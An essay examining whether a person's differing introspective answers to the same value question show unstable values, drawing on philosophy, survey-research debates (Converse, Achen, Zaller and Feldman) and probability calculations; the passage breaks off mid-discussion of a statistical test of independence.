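# Value fragility under introspection: whether differing answers show unstable values

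## The argument from differing answers to unstable values

People who ask themselves what they value often answer differently on different occasions. The instability argument is that these differing answers show the values themselves to be unstable, meaning that things do not keep mattering to a person in the same way over time. Its main rival is the distribution view, on which a value is a set of possible answers, each with a probability, and a person who introspects draws one answer from the set. On this view, even a perfectly stable value should produce differing answers.

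Suppose someone knows a painful truth that their dying friend does not. On ten evenings they ask themselves whether they would tell the friend, and they answer yes eight times and no twice. They have no reason to change their answer between evenings, since the friend is no sicker, the truth is no worse, and nobody offers a new argument. Judging only from these ten answers, is the person's value unstable?

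(“Value fragility” also names a claim about outcomes, familiar from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, that a future strongly optimised for slightly different values would be worth little by one's own.)

### Values and what people say about them

In *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a value as a collection of dispositions. Someone who values a thing tends to believe it is valuable, tends to want to engage with it, and is prone to feelings such as loss or betrayal over it. Believing that something is valuable is not enough. Callard, for example, is glad that square dancing exists but has no interest in doing it. Honesty can be a value in this full sense. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking distinguishes honesty as a norm that helps people coordinate from honesty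 as a way of living that a person prefers and endorses for themselves. The person with the dying friend is looking for the second kind.

The person answers by introspection, which means attending to their own attitudes instead of to the world outside. Each act of introspecting and answering is an occasion, so the ten evenings are ten occasions. A value statement is what the person says at the end of an occasion about what matters to them or which of two things matters more. Here "yes" is short for "being honest with my friend matters more to me than sparing them pain", and "no" for the reverse. The value statement is a sentence, and the value is what the sentence is about. The distinction matters because the instability argument starts from the sentences and draws a conclusion about the value.

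Mood is one of several other things that can affect an answer and be mistaken for a value. In the discussion under *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter complains that people take the “mood of the moment” for their fundamental nature. Another describes falling ill and finding that singing, normally a great love, feels meaningless. Most people would attribute that to the illness and wait for it to pass. A “no” given on a weary evening may likewise reflect tiredness rather than a value.

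The answer also depends on beliefs about facts. If the person came to think that the friend had a week to live rather than a year, they might switch from yes to no while still valuing honesty and kindness as much as before. The word "would" can also cause confusion, because someone who answers "no, I would lose my nerve" is predicting their own conduct, not judging which value matters more. The person has to understand the question as being about what they would choose, given what they care about.

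Plans also differ from values. Callard offers her habit of buying dresses as an example of a value that might clash with wanting space in her bedroom. Hanson replies that buying the dresses is a strategy, which a person chooses based on both values and beliefs. “I'll tell them on Sunday, when their sister is there” is a strategy too, and the person can drop it on Saturday without caring any less about honesty. Joe Edelman, who wants to build economic measures around values, concedes that values seem much less concrete than goals, plans or preferences. That is a large part of why it is hard to tell whether values are stable, whereas anyone can check whether a plan has changed.

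### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the instability argument has two premises about values in general and one about the person in question.

1. Access premise: a person who has a stable value can find it by introspection.
2. Sameness premise: a stable value that a person finds twice gives the same value statement both times.
3. The person's value statements differ.
4. Therefore, the person's value is not stable.

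The conclusion follows only if the access premise means that the person finds the value on every occasion, or at least on every occasion that is counted. It isn't enough that the person can find the value, since a person who can find their keys may still fail to find them on a given morning. On the stronger reading the argument works, because the person would have found a stable value on all ten evenings, and all ten statements would have matched.

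*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) presents a careful version of this argument. Many psychologists think that moral values anchor people's judgments across varied situations. If so, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue, people should at least judge exactly the same case the same way when they face it again. Changes in those judgments within days or weeks are evidence against the anchoring. People whose judgments change arbitrarily, they write, “seem to lack any underlying moral values” that guide those judgments.

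This is more cautious than the four steps above. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong speak of evidence rather than proof, and they count only changes without a reason. A person can reasonably keep one promise and break another if keeping the second would cause great harm, and they should sometimes change their mind when they meet a good counter-argument. The example of the ten evenings excludes such reasons by design, but it also shows a gap in the reasoning. The person may care about honesty just as much on every evening, and about kindness too, without either value settling what to do when the two conflict. Hanson remarks that people often leave their values unranked until a concrete conflict forces a choice. If that has happened here, the ranking is unstable, and it would be misleading to call the person's honesty unstable.

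The arguer can support the access premise, one of the two general premises, by pointing out that valuing feels like something from the inside. The speaker in EA Global's *Intrinsic Values* (2018) builds this into his preferred notion of a value, and concludes that the ghosts in Pac-Man, who chase the player without feeling anything about it, have no values in that sense. But a vivid feeling can still be hard to interpret, as when people with toothache point to the wrong tooth.

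The best support for the sameness premise is the contrast between morals and tastes. Nobody criticises a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and permissible on Tuesday, with no reason for the switch, can expect criticism. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments that support this contrast. People see a decision as a stronger commitment when they think it rests on moral grounds, and they see leaders who abandon a moral stance as hypocritical. I take these findings to be sound, but they concern what people demand of one another. Even if people ought to give matching answers, a stable value might not always produce them.

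Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also point out that two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be right. So if there is a right answer about the dying friend, the person got it wrong on at least two evenings out of ten. That is a good reason to trust any single evening's answer less, but not yet a reason to think the value changed, since someone whose value never changed could state it correctly eight times and incorrectly twice.

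### Where the rivals get off

That last possibility is the error view, on which a value is fixed and people sometimes misread it when they introspect. Its defenders reject the access premise in the strong form that the argument needs. They might say, for example, that the person put honesty first on all ten evenings but misread themselves on two of them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider a related idea when they ask how much of the change in their data is measurement error, the gap between an observed value and a true one. They also cite research in which people's introspective access to their own judgments and decisions is often inaccurate.

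Defenders of the distribution view can grant that introspection worked every time, but they reject the sameness premise. The teaching notes *Stats* distinguish a deterministic variable, which has one fixed value, from a random variable, which can take a different value at each observation. Accepting the sameness premise means treating a person's value as deterministic, but on the distribution view it is random.

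*The Language of Simulation*, a textbook chapter on probability, represents a basketball player who makes 90% of free throws as a box of ten tickets, nine labeled "make" and one labeled "miss". Drawing the "miss" doesn't mean the player has become worse. For the person with the dying friend, the box might hold eight tickets marked "yes" and two marked "no". Each evening the person draws one, reads it out correctly and puts it back. The answers can differ over the ten evenings, but on this view the value is stable because the tickets in the box stay the same.

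The basketball comparison fits the error view rather better than the distribution view, though, because a free throw has a target and a miss is a failure to hit it. The player has a fixed aim and an unreliable arm. On the distribution view, the two evenings of "no" express what the person values just as much as the eight evenings of "yes" do.

Defenders of the distribution view need to make a claim that could turn out false, such as that the tickets in the box do not change. That claim has consequences for what answers to expect over the next ten evenings. Without such a claim, one might worry that any string of answers could come from some box, so that nobody's values could ever count as unstable. Hanson raises a similar worry about the reply that values simply depend on context. A person may say that it is fine to want the blue pen today and the red pen tomorrow, but someone who keeps insisting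 that their values need no particular structure can no longer use consistency to test them.

Another view, called the construction view, is that people make up an answer when asked instead of storing one, so there is nothing for introspection to find.

### Four things “unstable” can mean

This report has not yet defined “unstable,” and much of the instability argument's appeal depends on leaving it undefined. The title of another essay, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, groups together three different charges. “Unstable” has at least four meanings in this argument.

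The mildest claim is that the answers vary. Spread is how widely they vary while the distribution behind them stays the same. A box with eight yes tickets and two no tickets has some spread, one with five of each has more, and one with ten yes tickets has none.

Drift is a change over time in the distribution itself. Callard tells of collecting books when she was young and sincerely valuing them as physical objects, until she realised that she cared about the ideas in them. Now she throws books out after reading them. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* uses the example of a person deciding whether to have a child, who knows that having one may change what they value. It proposes that they give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Drift need not be a fault. Callard would not describe her change as one, and it would be somewhat worrying if a person's values never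 changed between fifteen and fifty.

Sensitivity is how far a small, morally irrelevant change in setting moves the answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention possible influences such as tiredness, drink and a smelly bin beside the computer, but they did not test them. Sensitivity is easily confused with drift. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on how far people can trust values other than their own, imagines a heart that is never quite the same again after a book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion. If the indigestion had a lasting effect, that would be drift, however trivial the cause, whereas it would show sensitivity if it changed only that night's answer and the person was back to normal the next morning.

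Finally, a person's values might be unstable in that reflection never settles them. As the person thinks longer and harder about the friend, the answer keeps changing, or it settles differently depending on where they began. Carlsmith suspects something like this about people in general. He compares human minds to a heap of interconnected kludges and says that how people resolve their inner tensions depends on particulars. He offers this as a worry, not a finding, and his main concern is whether different people would end up agreeing. But if he is right, one person could perhaps reach different answers after starting on different evenings.

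The fourth step, "the person's value is not stable", can be read in four ways. If it means only that the answers vary, it is true but repeats the third step. If it means that the distribution has drifted, the total of eight and two is poor evidence, because it would be the same whether the two noes came on the third and seventh evenings or on the last two. Checking for drift would require knowing the order of the answers and asking again a month later. If it means that trifles move the answer, checking would require knowing what was different about the evenings of "no", and the person kept no record of that. Sensitivity to trifles could well explain the variation, but it could also be absent. If it means that reflection would never settle the matter, ten short sittings are hardly a test, since the person never tried reflecting at length.

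Two noes in ten show that the person's answers vary, and "unstable" is a fair word for that. They don't show that the person should expect to care about different things next year, that the smell of the kitchen determines what they owe a friend, or that further thought is useless. The word "unstable" also suggests these stronger claims, and it is easy to slip into them because the milder one is so well supported. Each would be a serious thing to learn about oneself and would call for a different response.

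## Deciding what the answers are reports of

Eight yeses and two noes are consistent with the error view, the distribution view and the construction view, so thinking harder about one person and one dying friend will not show what the answers are reports of.

Political scientists have argued over much the same question since the 1960s, with many more answers to study. Their data come from surveys in which respondents changed their answers between interviews. The questions were about public policy and people answered them quickly, so we can learn little from the results about someone who spends an evening thinking about what they owe a friend, though the political scientists' reasoning applies better to that case.

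### Converse: no opinion to report

The Survey Research Center interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and repeated its policy questions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse reported that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by tossing a coin. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute that followed, Smith (1981) puts the correlation between answers two years apart at 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match.

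Converse rejected the obvious explanation, that people had changed their minds, for two reasons, both of which count against gradual change. First, the overall percentages hardly moved, so conversions in one direction would have had to cancel conversions in the other almost exactly. Second, answers four years apart typically matched about as well as answers two years apart. The second reason is stronger, because conversions do sometimes cancel, but people whose opinions were gradually changing should have ended up further from their old answers after four years than after two.

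His alternative became known as the black-and-white model. In it, some people have a real opinion that never changes, and everyone else picks a side at random each time. Suppose that of a hundred people, twenty have a real opinion and eighty toss a coin. Between the first two interviews, forty of the coin-tossers switch sides and forty repeat their answer. Everyone who switched must be a coin-tosser, so their third answer should bear no relation to their second. The sixty who gave the same answer twice are the twenty with real opinions and forty coin-tossers, so their third answers should match their second more often than chance, but far from always.

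This prediction fitted the data almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse accepted that a small number of people had really changed their minds about those. He concluded that large parts of the electorate “simply do not have meaningful beliefs” even on issues that politicians fight over. Smith notes that in the extreme case, 80 percent had no real position. Converse thought these people answered anyway out of politeness or to hide their ignorance.

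This resembles the instability argument, but Converse inferred that many people had no attitude at all and that the rest had perfectly stable ones. This is a bleak version of the construction view, because it leaves people very little to construct an answer from.

Independent evidence suggests that people supply opinions they don't have. Smith cites experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of people who said they didn't know by 20 to 25 percentage points. When the 1978 General Social Survey asked people to rank themselves from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know when the interviewer didn't mention that option, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer offered it. In an older study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, between 14% and 47% of those who could not define a term in a question still gave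 an opinion on it.

I would not push this evidence too far, because someone who doesn't know whether the federal budget is balanced may still care a good deal about thrift. That ignorance shows that the person's opinion about a policy is flimsy, but it doesn't show how firmly they hold the value behind it.

### Achen: real opinions, bad questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalyzed the same interviews. His model treats each recorded answer as the respondent's true opinion plus an error caused by vague wording and vague response categories. With three interviews, he could estimate the error separately from real change in opinion. He found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions rather than the respondents.

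If Converse was right, the errors should be concentrated among people who pay little attention to politics. But Achen found only slight differences across the population in how well people understood the questions. He also considered whether people might look consistent merely because they tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. But giving liberal answers to both civil rights questions required agreeing with one and disagreeing with the other, and the answers to this pair were among the most strongly correlated after correction.

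Converse replied, reasonably, that the team that wrote these questions had written reliable ones on other subjects, and could presumably do the same for public policy. He added that political elites gave coherent answers to the same simplistic questions. But Smith points out that the elites often got notably different questions. Achen observes that Converse himself reported having to revise the questions for congressmen, who found the simple wording hard to answer, which rather supports Achen's view.

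Achen's position is a form of the error view, although he attributes the error to the question rather than to the introspection. On an account like his, the person with the dying friend might have read their own value correctly every time and answered differently because "Would I tell?" doesn't specify what telling involves. If they pictured a gentle hint on the eight evenings and a full disclosure on the other two, the same fixed value could produce both answers.

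Smith objects that every version of the error view assumes from the start that real attitudes are stable and that responses merely vary around them. Any variation in the responses then looks like confirmation, so the stability of attitudes is settled by definition rather than by the data. Smith also criticizes Converse's notion of a non-attitude, which ranged from complete incomprehension to a sincere opinion formed on the spot. Smith suspects that there is a continuum from having an attitude to having none, and that a model with only two kinds of people hides it.

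The people who knew these data best disagreed about whether respondents had opinions at all. But Smith notes that those who blamed the questions rejected real change in opinions as an explanation for the differing answers, just as Converse had.

### Zaller and Feldman: many considerations, few in mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, thought that neither side had explained its central concept. Converse had come to describe attitudes as more or less "crystallized", but the only way anyone had proposed to measure crystallisation was by the stability it was meant to explain. The other side typically attributed half or more of the variation in answers to measurement error, but nobody had said what that error consisted of. Zaller and Feldman complained that the term was little more than another name for unexplained variance.

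Zaller and Feldman began with a survey that put the same questions to the same people in January and June 1980. One asked whether America should try hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a big mistake. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, which Zaller and Feldman reduced to "cooperate", "middle" and "tougher", plus a category for the unsure. On questions like this, between 45% and 55% of people gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

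Half the respondents changed their answer to the Russia question within six months, but most of them moved into or out of the middle and unsure categories. Only about 13% crossed from one side to the other. A person who wavers between "tougher" and "not sure" has not reversed a value. How often answers differ also depends partly on how many options the question offers.

Zaller and Feldman's own account uses the term "consideration" for any reason to favour one side of an issue over the other. They assume that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, and that people answer by averaging the considerations in mind at that moment. They also assume that which considerations come to mind depends partly on chance, with recently used ones somewhat more likely to appear. They use this greater likelihood to explain the effects of question order as well.

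One of their respondents, a teacher, favoured more government spending in May, saying the country's schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher sounded sure both times. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the teacher's mix of feelings about government may have stayed the same between May and June, but a different part of it came to mind in each interview.

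They looked for such considerations directly in a 1987 pilot study that interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. It asked about government job guarantees, aid to Black Americans, and government services and spending. Half the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their mind. The other half first said what each side of the question brought to mind, and then answered. Coders then marked which side each remark favoured.

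Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% of those who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of conflict, compared with about 75% of those who had to stop and think first. We would expect this rise if people have more reasons than they use in a quick answer.

People with conflicting thoughts were also more likely to change their answers. Among those who explained themselves after answering, between 87% and 96% of people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both months, compared with between 50% and 59% of people whose remarks were evenly divided. These figures are close to the 100% and 50% that the theory implies, but the evenly divided groups contained only seven to eleven people each. The pattern was weaker among those who stopped to think before answering, which Zaller and Feldman attribute mostly to coding errors. Another possible reason is that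 people who explain an answer they have just given may offer only the reasons that justify it, which would make their remarks match their answers whatever had produced the answers. Zaller and Feldman do not claim that the link between thoughts and answers proves which caused which.

Zaller and Feldman found that conflict measured within a single interview barely predicted who would change their answer. The connection appeared only when they pooled the remarks from both months. Like the teacher, people were often unaware in one interview of the reasons that moved them in the other, which is a particular problem for anyone who relies on introspection.

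### Considerations and tickets

Zaller and Feldman's account has elements of both the construction view and the distribution view. They say that most people have no true attitude at the level of detail that surveys ask about, and compose one when asked, which fits the construction view. But the considerations people draw on exist beforehand, and in Zaller and Feldman's own illustration the mixture stays constant, which fits the distribution view. They imagine a person whose considerations favour the liberal side 80% of the time. If this person answers each time from a single consideration drawn at random, the answers will fluctuate, but over the long run 80% of them will be liberal.

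In Zaller and Feldman's account, a person's considerations are like a box of eight yes tickets and two no tickets, with reasons written on them. The person makes up the answer from tickets already in the box. A defender of the distribution view can therefore accept nearly all of this account and add that the mix of tickets is the person's value.

One complication is that people may draw more than one ticket. Suppose the person with the dying friend independently draws three equally weighted reasons each evening and goes with the majority. If 80% of the reasons in the box favour telling, they will answer yes about 90% of the time, or about 94% if they draw five. So a person who considers more reasons will give steadier answers, even though the contents of the box are the same. Zaller and Feldman draw the same inference about politically informed people, who can call more considerations to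 mind, and they cite later studies in which such people do answer more steadily.

The complication also works in reverse. If the person considers three reasons an evening and says yes eight times in ten, only about 71% of their reasons need to favour telling. The split in the answers can therefore differ from the split in the reasons, and a defender of the distribution view has to say which of the two is the value. I think the reasons are the better candidate, because the person carries them from one evening to the next, whereas the split in the answers also depends on how long the person happens to think.

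None of this settled the dispute in political science. *Decomposing Public Opinion*, by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, still lists evidence on both sides. The evidence against stable preferences includes the low correlations over time, the open-ended interviews and the many experiments in which a prompt changes the answer. Defenders of stable preferences reply that measurement error can make stable attitudes look volatile, and that many of the prompts change answers by giving people information.

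### Older and newer distributions

The idea that a judgment is a draw from a distribution is much older than this dispute. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that a person's impressions of the same object vary around an average. When a person compares two objects, they compare two momentary impressions, so the object that usually makes the weaker impression will sometimes make the stronger one. Thurstone applied this idea to moral judgment by asking students which of two crimes was more serious.

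In its simple form, his rule is

P(A over B) = Φ(d / s)

where d is the difference between the average impressions, s is the standard deviation of that difference from one comparison to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An 80% chance of yes corresponds to a ratio of about 0.84. So if honesty with the friend matters more on average than sparing them pain, and the gap is 0.84 times the typical fluctuation, the person will say yes on about eight evenings in ten. If the fluctuation were half as large, they would say yes about 95% of the time.

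According to the formula, answers can split because the person cares about both things almost equally or because the impressions fluctuate a great deal. Ten answers give only the ratio of d to s. They also can't show whether the value itself fluctuates, because every number would stay the same on the error view, which treats d as a fixed difference in value and s as noise in perceiving it.

Economists later built random utility models on the same idea. In a version due to H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, a person has many rankings, each with a probability, and on each occasion chooses rationally by one of them. This is a very literal statement of the distribution view. But many economists who use such models treat the random part as representing what the researcher cannot observe about the chooser, so the models' popularity is not much evidence that values are random.

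The models are also limited because, with four or more options, different collections of rankings can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose someone always ranks honesty and kindness above thrift and tidiness, but the order within each pair varies, going each way half the time. Thrift might beat tidiness only on evenings when honesty beats kindness, or only on evenings when kindness beats honesty. If the person makes only one choice an evening, no record of their choices, however long, will distinguish these two possibilities.

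But people's choices can contradict a random utility model, which partly answers the worry that any set of answers could come from some box of rankings. If the box stays the same, adding an option can never make a person more likely to choose an existing one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that consumers sometimes break this rule. Adding an inferior product can increase the share of people who choose the product it resembles, which no fixed box of rankings can explain.

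In personality psychology, William Fleeson gave the distribution view its best-known empirical support. He had people report several times a day, for two to three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment, such as how talkative or organised they were. The typical person moved through nearly every level of every trait. Extraverts, for example, spent a fair amount of time acting like introverts. But each person's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another, and how much each person varied was also fairly stable. In a 2001 paper, Fleeson concluded that a trait is a distribution of momentary states.

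Fleeson's findings establish that a person's behaviour can vary widely from hour to hour and still be very stable from week to week. They do not establish that values are distributions, because a person can act quietly at a party without thinking that quietness matters more than company. But anyone who finds the same combination suspicious in values needs to explain why values should differ from behaviour.

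*Confidence in evaluations and value-based decisions reflects variation in experienced values* (2022) provides the closest evidence about valuing. It reports two preregistered experiments testing the hypothesis that past experiences of an object leave behind a distribution of values, and that people's confidence in an evaluation depends on how spread out that distribution is. If so, a person would feel less sure of their rating of a café that has been sometimes wonderful and sometimes dreadful than of one that has always been good, even if the two had the same average.

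If that is right, people have some access to the spread as well as to the answer, and someone who says "yes, but I'm not sure" about the dying friend may be accurately reporting a wide distribution. But it is hard to know how far to trust the feeling. The experiments concern experienced values of objects, not a conflict between honesty and kindness, and the teacher in Zaller and Feldman's study expressed strong views in both directions. Confidence may not track the spread when only one part of the distribution comes to mind.

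### Preferences made to order

The strongest evidence for construction comes from experiments in which people contradict themselves within a single session. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets of roughly equal expected value. One bet in each pair offered a likely but small prize, such as a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other offered a larger but less likely prize, such as a 33% chance of winning $16. People chose one bet from each pair and also priced each bet on its own.

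Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people use different methods for the two tasks. They attend mostly to the chance of winning when they choose, but when they name a price, they start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards too little.

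Random error does not explain this well. If people had a fixed preference and merely made mistakes, or drew from one unchanging distribution for both tasks, the contradictions should have run about equally in both directions, but they ran overwhelmingly in one. Slovic and Lichtenstein later argued that in many situations people construct a preference rather than look one up, and that how a question is asked partly shapes the preference they construct. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea with an old joke about a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, while two other umpires say they call pitches as they see them or as they are.

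People still have values on this view. Slovic and Lichtenstein expected people to construct preferences mainly when the options are unfamiliar or when a choice means giving up one good thing for another. Few people have to construct a preference for health over illness. Brookings' *Is Popular Rule Possible?* similarly argues that research gives no reason to doubt that citizens have meaningful political values, but ample reason to doubt that those values are complete and coherent enough to yield a preference on every policy.

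Most people have seldom faced a choice like the one about the dying friend, and it sets two things they care about against each other. The construction view is therefore most plausible for the ranking of honesty over kindness in this one case, and much less plausible for the person's concern for honesty.

Even if defenders of the distribution view accept that people compose their answers from stored reasons, the two views differ about what happens when the question stays the same but the method of asking changes. If there is a single distribution, choosing between options and putting a price on them should both sample from it. If the method partly determines the distribution, then the distribution is undefined until the method is fixed. Someone who introspects in the same chair every evening may therefore have a steady distribution that reflects the routine as much as the person.

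### A spread-out value and an uncertain one

So far "not sure" has covered two cases. A person may be unsure what they value even though there is a definite fact about it, or they may know quite well that their value is spread out.

According to *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, by Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, a person has value uncertainty if, at a given moment, they cannot decide how to rank several values or how far apart the values are. They have value instability if the ranking or the distances change over time. The distances matter because someone may be certain that they prefer coffee to tea and tea to wine without knowing whether the first preference is stronger than the second.

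Hermerén and colleagues' hardest case is a three-year-old whose cancer keeps coming back. Her parents and doctors must decide whether to put her through another transplant. The paper observes that as the relapses continue, people's view of the right decision may change from day to day or even hour to hour, although neither the situation nor anyone's information has changed. The ten evenings show the same pattern, with much less at stake.

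By Hermerén and colleagues' definition, the parents' values are unstable, and so are those of the person with the dying friend. The definition requires that the person change their *opinion* about the ranking, and people can change their opinion of a thing because the thing has changed or because they have come to see it better. The definition is meant to describe a change in values, but it also fits a person whose values have not changed.

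In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell try to separate these cases by comparing a person's values to an object that exists only on a television screen. A viewer can still learn about such an object. If the viewer notices a scratch that also appears in earlier images, the viewer's beliefs have changed, whereas if the earlier images show no scratch, the object itself has changed. For values, the screen is the brain's stream of reward signals, which are roughly how good or bad things feel.

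They imagine someone who believes they value power and then feels unexpectedly squeamish about trampling on others to get it. On reflection, the person realises they would have felt this way all along. Their values stayed the same, but they had been wrong about how much they valued power. Ageing and having children are different because the signals themselves change from one consistent pattern to another.

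A person should also discount some signals. If half of a television screen goes blue, the viewer concludes that the television is broken, not that the object on screen has turned into a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush the same way. It is hard, though, to say what counts as a fault. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter mentions rats that dislike salt until they are deprived of it, then seek it out. One could say that the rats' values changed, or that they valued a healthy balance throughout. The reply is to prefer whichever description explains the signals more simply.

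By that standard, the two scattered noes in ten evenings do not call for ten different values, or even two. A single steady mixture describes the answers more simply than a value that changes on the third evening, changes back on the fourth, and does the same on the seventh and eighth. But a fixed value with occasional misreadings is also a short description, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between it and a steady mixture. Wentworth and Lorell also concede that a person's signals might not have any compact description in terms of values, in which case, they say, the sceptic who denies that there is anything to estimate would be right.

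More evenings would not decide the matter, even though uncertainty about a fixed value should shrink as evidence accumulates while a spread-out value stays spread out. After a thousand evenings with 800 yeses, a defender of the error view will be very confident that honesty comes first and will treat the next no as a slip. A defender of the distribution view will be equally confident that the split is about eighty to twenty and will treat the next no as a valid expression of the value. Both have the same numbers and will make the same forecast for the following evening.

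Better evidence would come from the feelings and behavior that go with valuing. If the person misreads a fixed value on the evenings they answer "no", their feelings should sometimes conflict with that answer. They might feel uneasy after saying no, or catch themselves planning how to break the news. If the whole value varies, their feelings should vary with the answer. On an evening of "no", they would feel relieved at the thought of keeping silent, and the friend's peace of mind would seem the obvious thing to protect. This test is not decisive, because a strong mood could change both the answer and the feelings. But the two views predict different feelings, so the test can help distinguish them in a way that a longer tally of yeses and noes cannot.

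### Whether anyone can endorse a distribution

One may object that a distribution is the wrong kind of thing to be a value. People endorse their values. They defend them to others and feel ashamed when they betray them. The person with the dying friend might endorse honesty or sparing people pain, but nobody endorses "yes with probability 0.8" as a principle.

The reply draws on Callard's account of a value as a collection of dispositions. Nobody endorses these dispositions either. A person who values friendship endorses friendship, but probably has no view about their own tendency to feel hurt when a friend forgets to call, even though that tendency is part of how they value friendship. Dispositions can also be matters of chance, since someone can be disposed to blush at compliments without blushing at every one. So the distribution describes how the person values honesty or kindness, which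 is what they endorse.

This answers the objection as stated, but I do not think it resolves the worry behind it. Endorsement also separates the wants that people count as their own from the ones they merely have. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit refuses cigarettes on eight evenings out of ten and gives in with regret on the other two. It would be strange to conclude that smoking makes up a fifth of what the smoker values, but that conclusion follows if every response counts equally.

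According to a commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's essay, when a thing seems good but the thought of *oneself pursuing it* seems bad, people describe the wish as an urge that comes over them. When that thought seems good too, they say "I want this". The commenter adds that people draw this line in different places. For example, some say that a drug has hijacked them, and others say that they like the drug.

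A defender of the distribution view can therefore count only the answers that a person stands by when they give them. The smoker disowns the cigarette while lighting it, so it doesn't count. If the person with the dying friend says no while wishing they were the sort of person who would say yes, that answer doesn't count either. But if they say no wholeheartedly, as the teacher in the survey seems to have done in both months, the no is as much an endorsement as any of the yeses.

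The critic may be right that the person will disown a "no" the next morning, but on an evening when they answer "no", they may equally disown the previous night's "yes". Endorsement would then vary with the answers, so it couldn't be used as an independent test of them. One could favor "yes" because it is the more frequent answer, but it isn't clear why frequency should decide the matter.

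## Calculating how much the answers should differ

Frequencies may be a poor guide to which answer a person should stand by, but they allow a calculation that the instability argument leaves out. Suppose the box for the person with the dying friend holds eight yes tickets and two no tickets, and the draws are independent, so one evening's answer doesn't affect the chances for the next. We can then calculate how often the person's answers should differ if the box never changes.

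### Ten draws from one box

Two answers differ if the first is yes and the second is no, or the other way round. If p is the chance of a yes, then

P(two answers differ) = 2p(1 − p)

which is 0.32 when p is 0.8. So about one pair of evenings in three should disagree. Even someone with a 95% chance of yes should disagree with themselves on nearly one pair in ten.

The chance that all ten answers match is 0.8¹⁰ + 0.2¹⁰, or about 11%. The sameness premise of the instability argument implies that a stable value yields ten matching answers, which would be wrong for this person about nine times in ten. The most likely result is eight yeses, with a probability of 30%, and the number of yeses will be between seven and nine about 77% of the time.

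Reasoning in the other direction, from the answers to the box, is harder. Eight yeses in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any chance of yes from about 44% to about 97%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin each evening would get a split at least as lopsided as eight to two in about 11% of ten-evening sets. This gives little reason to think the person is tossing a coin, but ten answers cannot rule it out.

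Coin-tossing also affects how to interpret response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most frequent answer. Researchers use this score when they repeatedly ask people who should get a donated kidney. The ten evenings score 0.8. With two possible answers, the score can range only from 0.5 to 1. Coin-tossers average about 0.62 over ten answers, because ten tosses seldom split evenly and the more common side counts as the most frequent answer.

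This baseline depends on the number of answers. It is 0.75 for three answers and about 0.54 for a hundred, so a score of 0.75 would mean nothing in the first case and a good deal in the second. For the ten evenings, one can subtract the baseline and rescale:

(0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

By this measure, the person is a little less than halfway from coin-tossing to perfect agreement.

### What the order of the answers adds

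None of these figures depends on the order of the answers, so none of them can reveal drift. If someone answers yes five times and no five times in random order, all 252 possible arrangements are equally likely. Only two of them are a clean switch, with five of one answer followed by five of the other, so the chance of one is 2/252, or about 0.8%.

Eight yeses and two noes can be arranged in 45 ways. The probability that the noes fall on the last two evenings by chance is 1/45, which is low enough to raise a suspicion of drift. But the probability that they fall on any two consecutive evenings is 9/45, so two noes in a row are not unusual.

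A clean switch is evidence of drift because drift would make it much more likely, even though by chance it is no rarer than any other two arrangements. Suppose drift means that the chance of yes jumped once, from 90% to 10% or from 10% to 90%, and that the jump could have come after any of the first nine evenings. Five yeses followed by five noes are then about 25 times as probable as they are from ten tosses of a fair coin. The evidence is weaker if someone thinks of the pattern only after reading the answers, because every sequence fits some pattern.

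Answers can also clump together without drift. A person may remember last night's answer and repeat it, or a mood may last a week. Suppose someone repeats their previous answer 90% of the time and switches otherwise. This rule never changes, and in the long run they say yes half the time. But over ten evenings they have about a 39% chance of switching exactly once, compared with about 2% for someone who answers by tossing a coin. To tell a lingering mood from drift, one would have to space the occasions far enough apart for moods to pass, or continue long enough to see whether the old answer returns.

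Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, looked for such patterns in data from an experiment by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, in which eighteen people each made the same ten choices between gambles twenty times. For every pair of rounds, Birnbaum counted how many of the ten choices a person had reversed. He then shuffled that person's answers to each question among the rounds and counted again, 100,000 times. If the answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, shuffling should make no difference. If the person's preferences changed during the experiment, neighbouring rounds should resemble each other more than distant ones, and shuffling will remove that resemblance.

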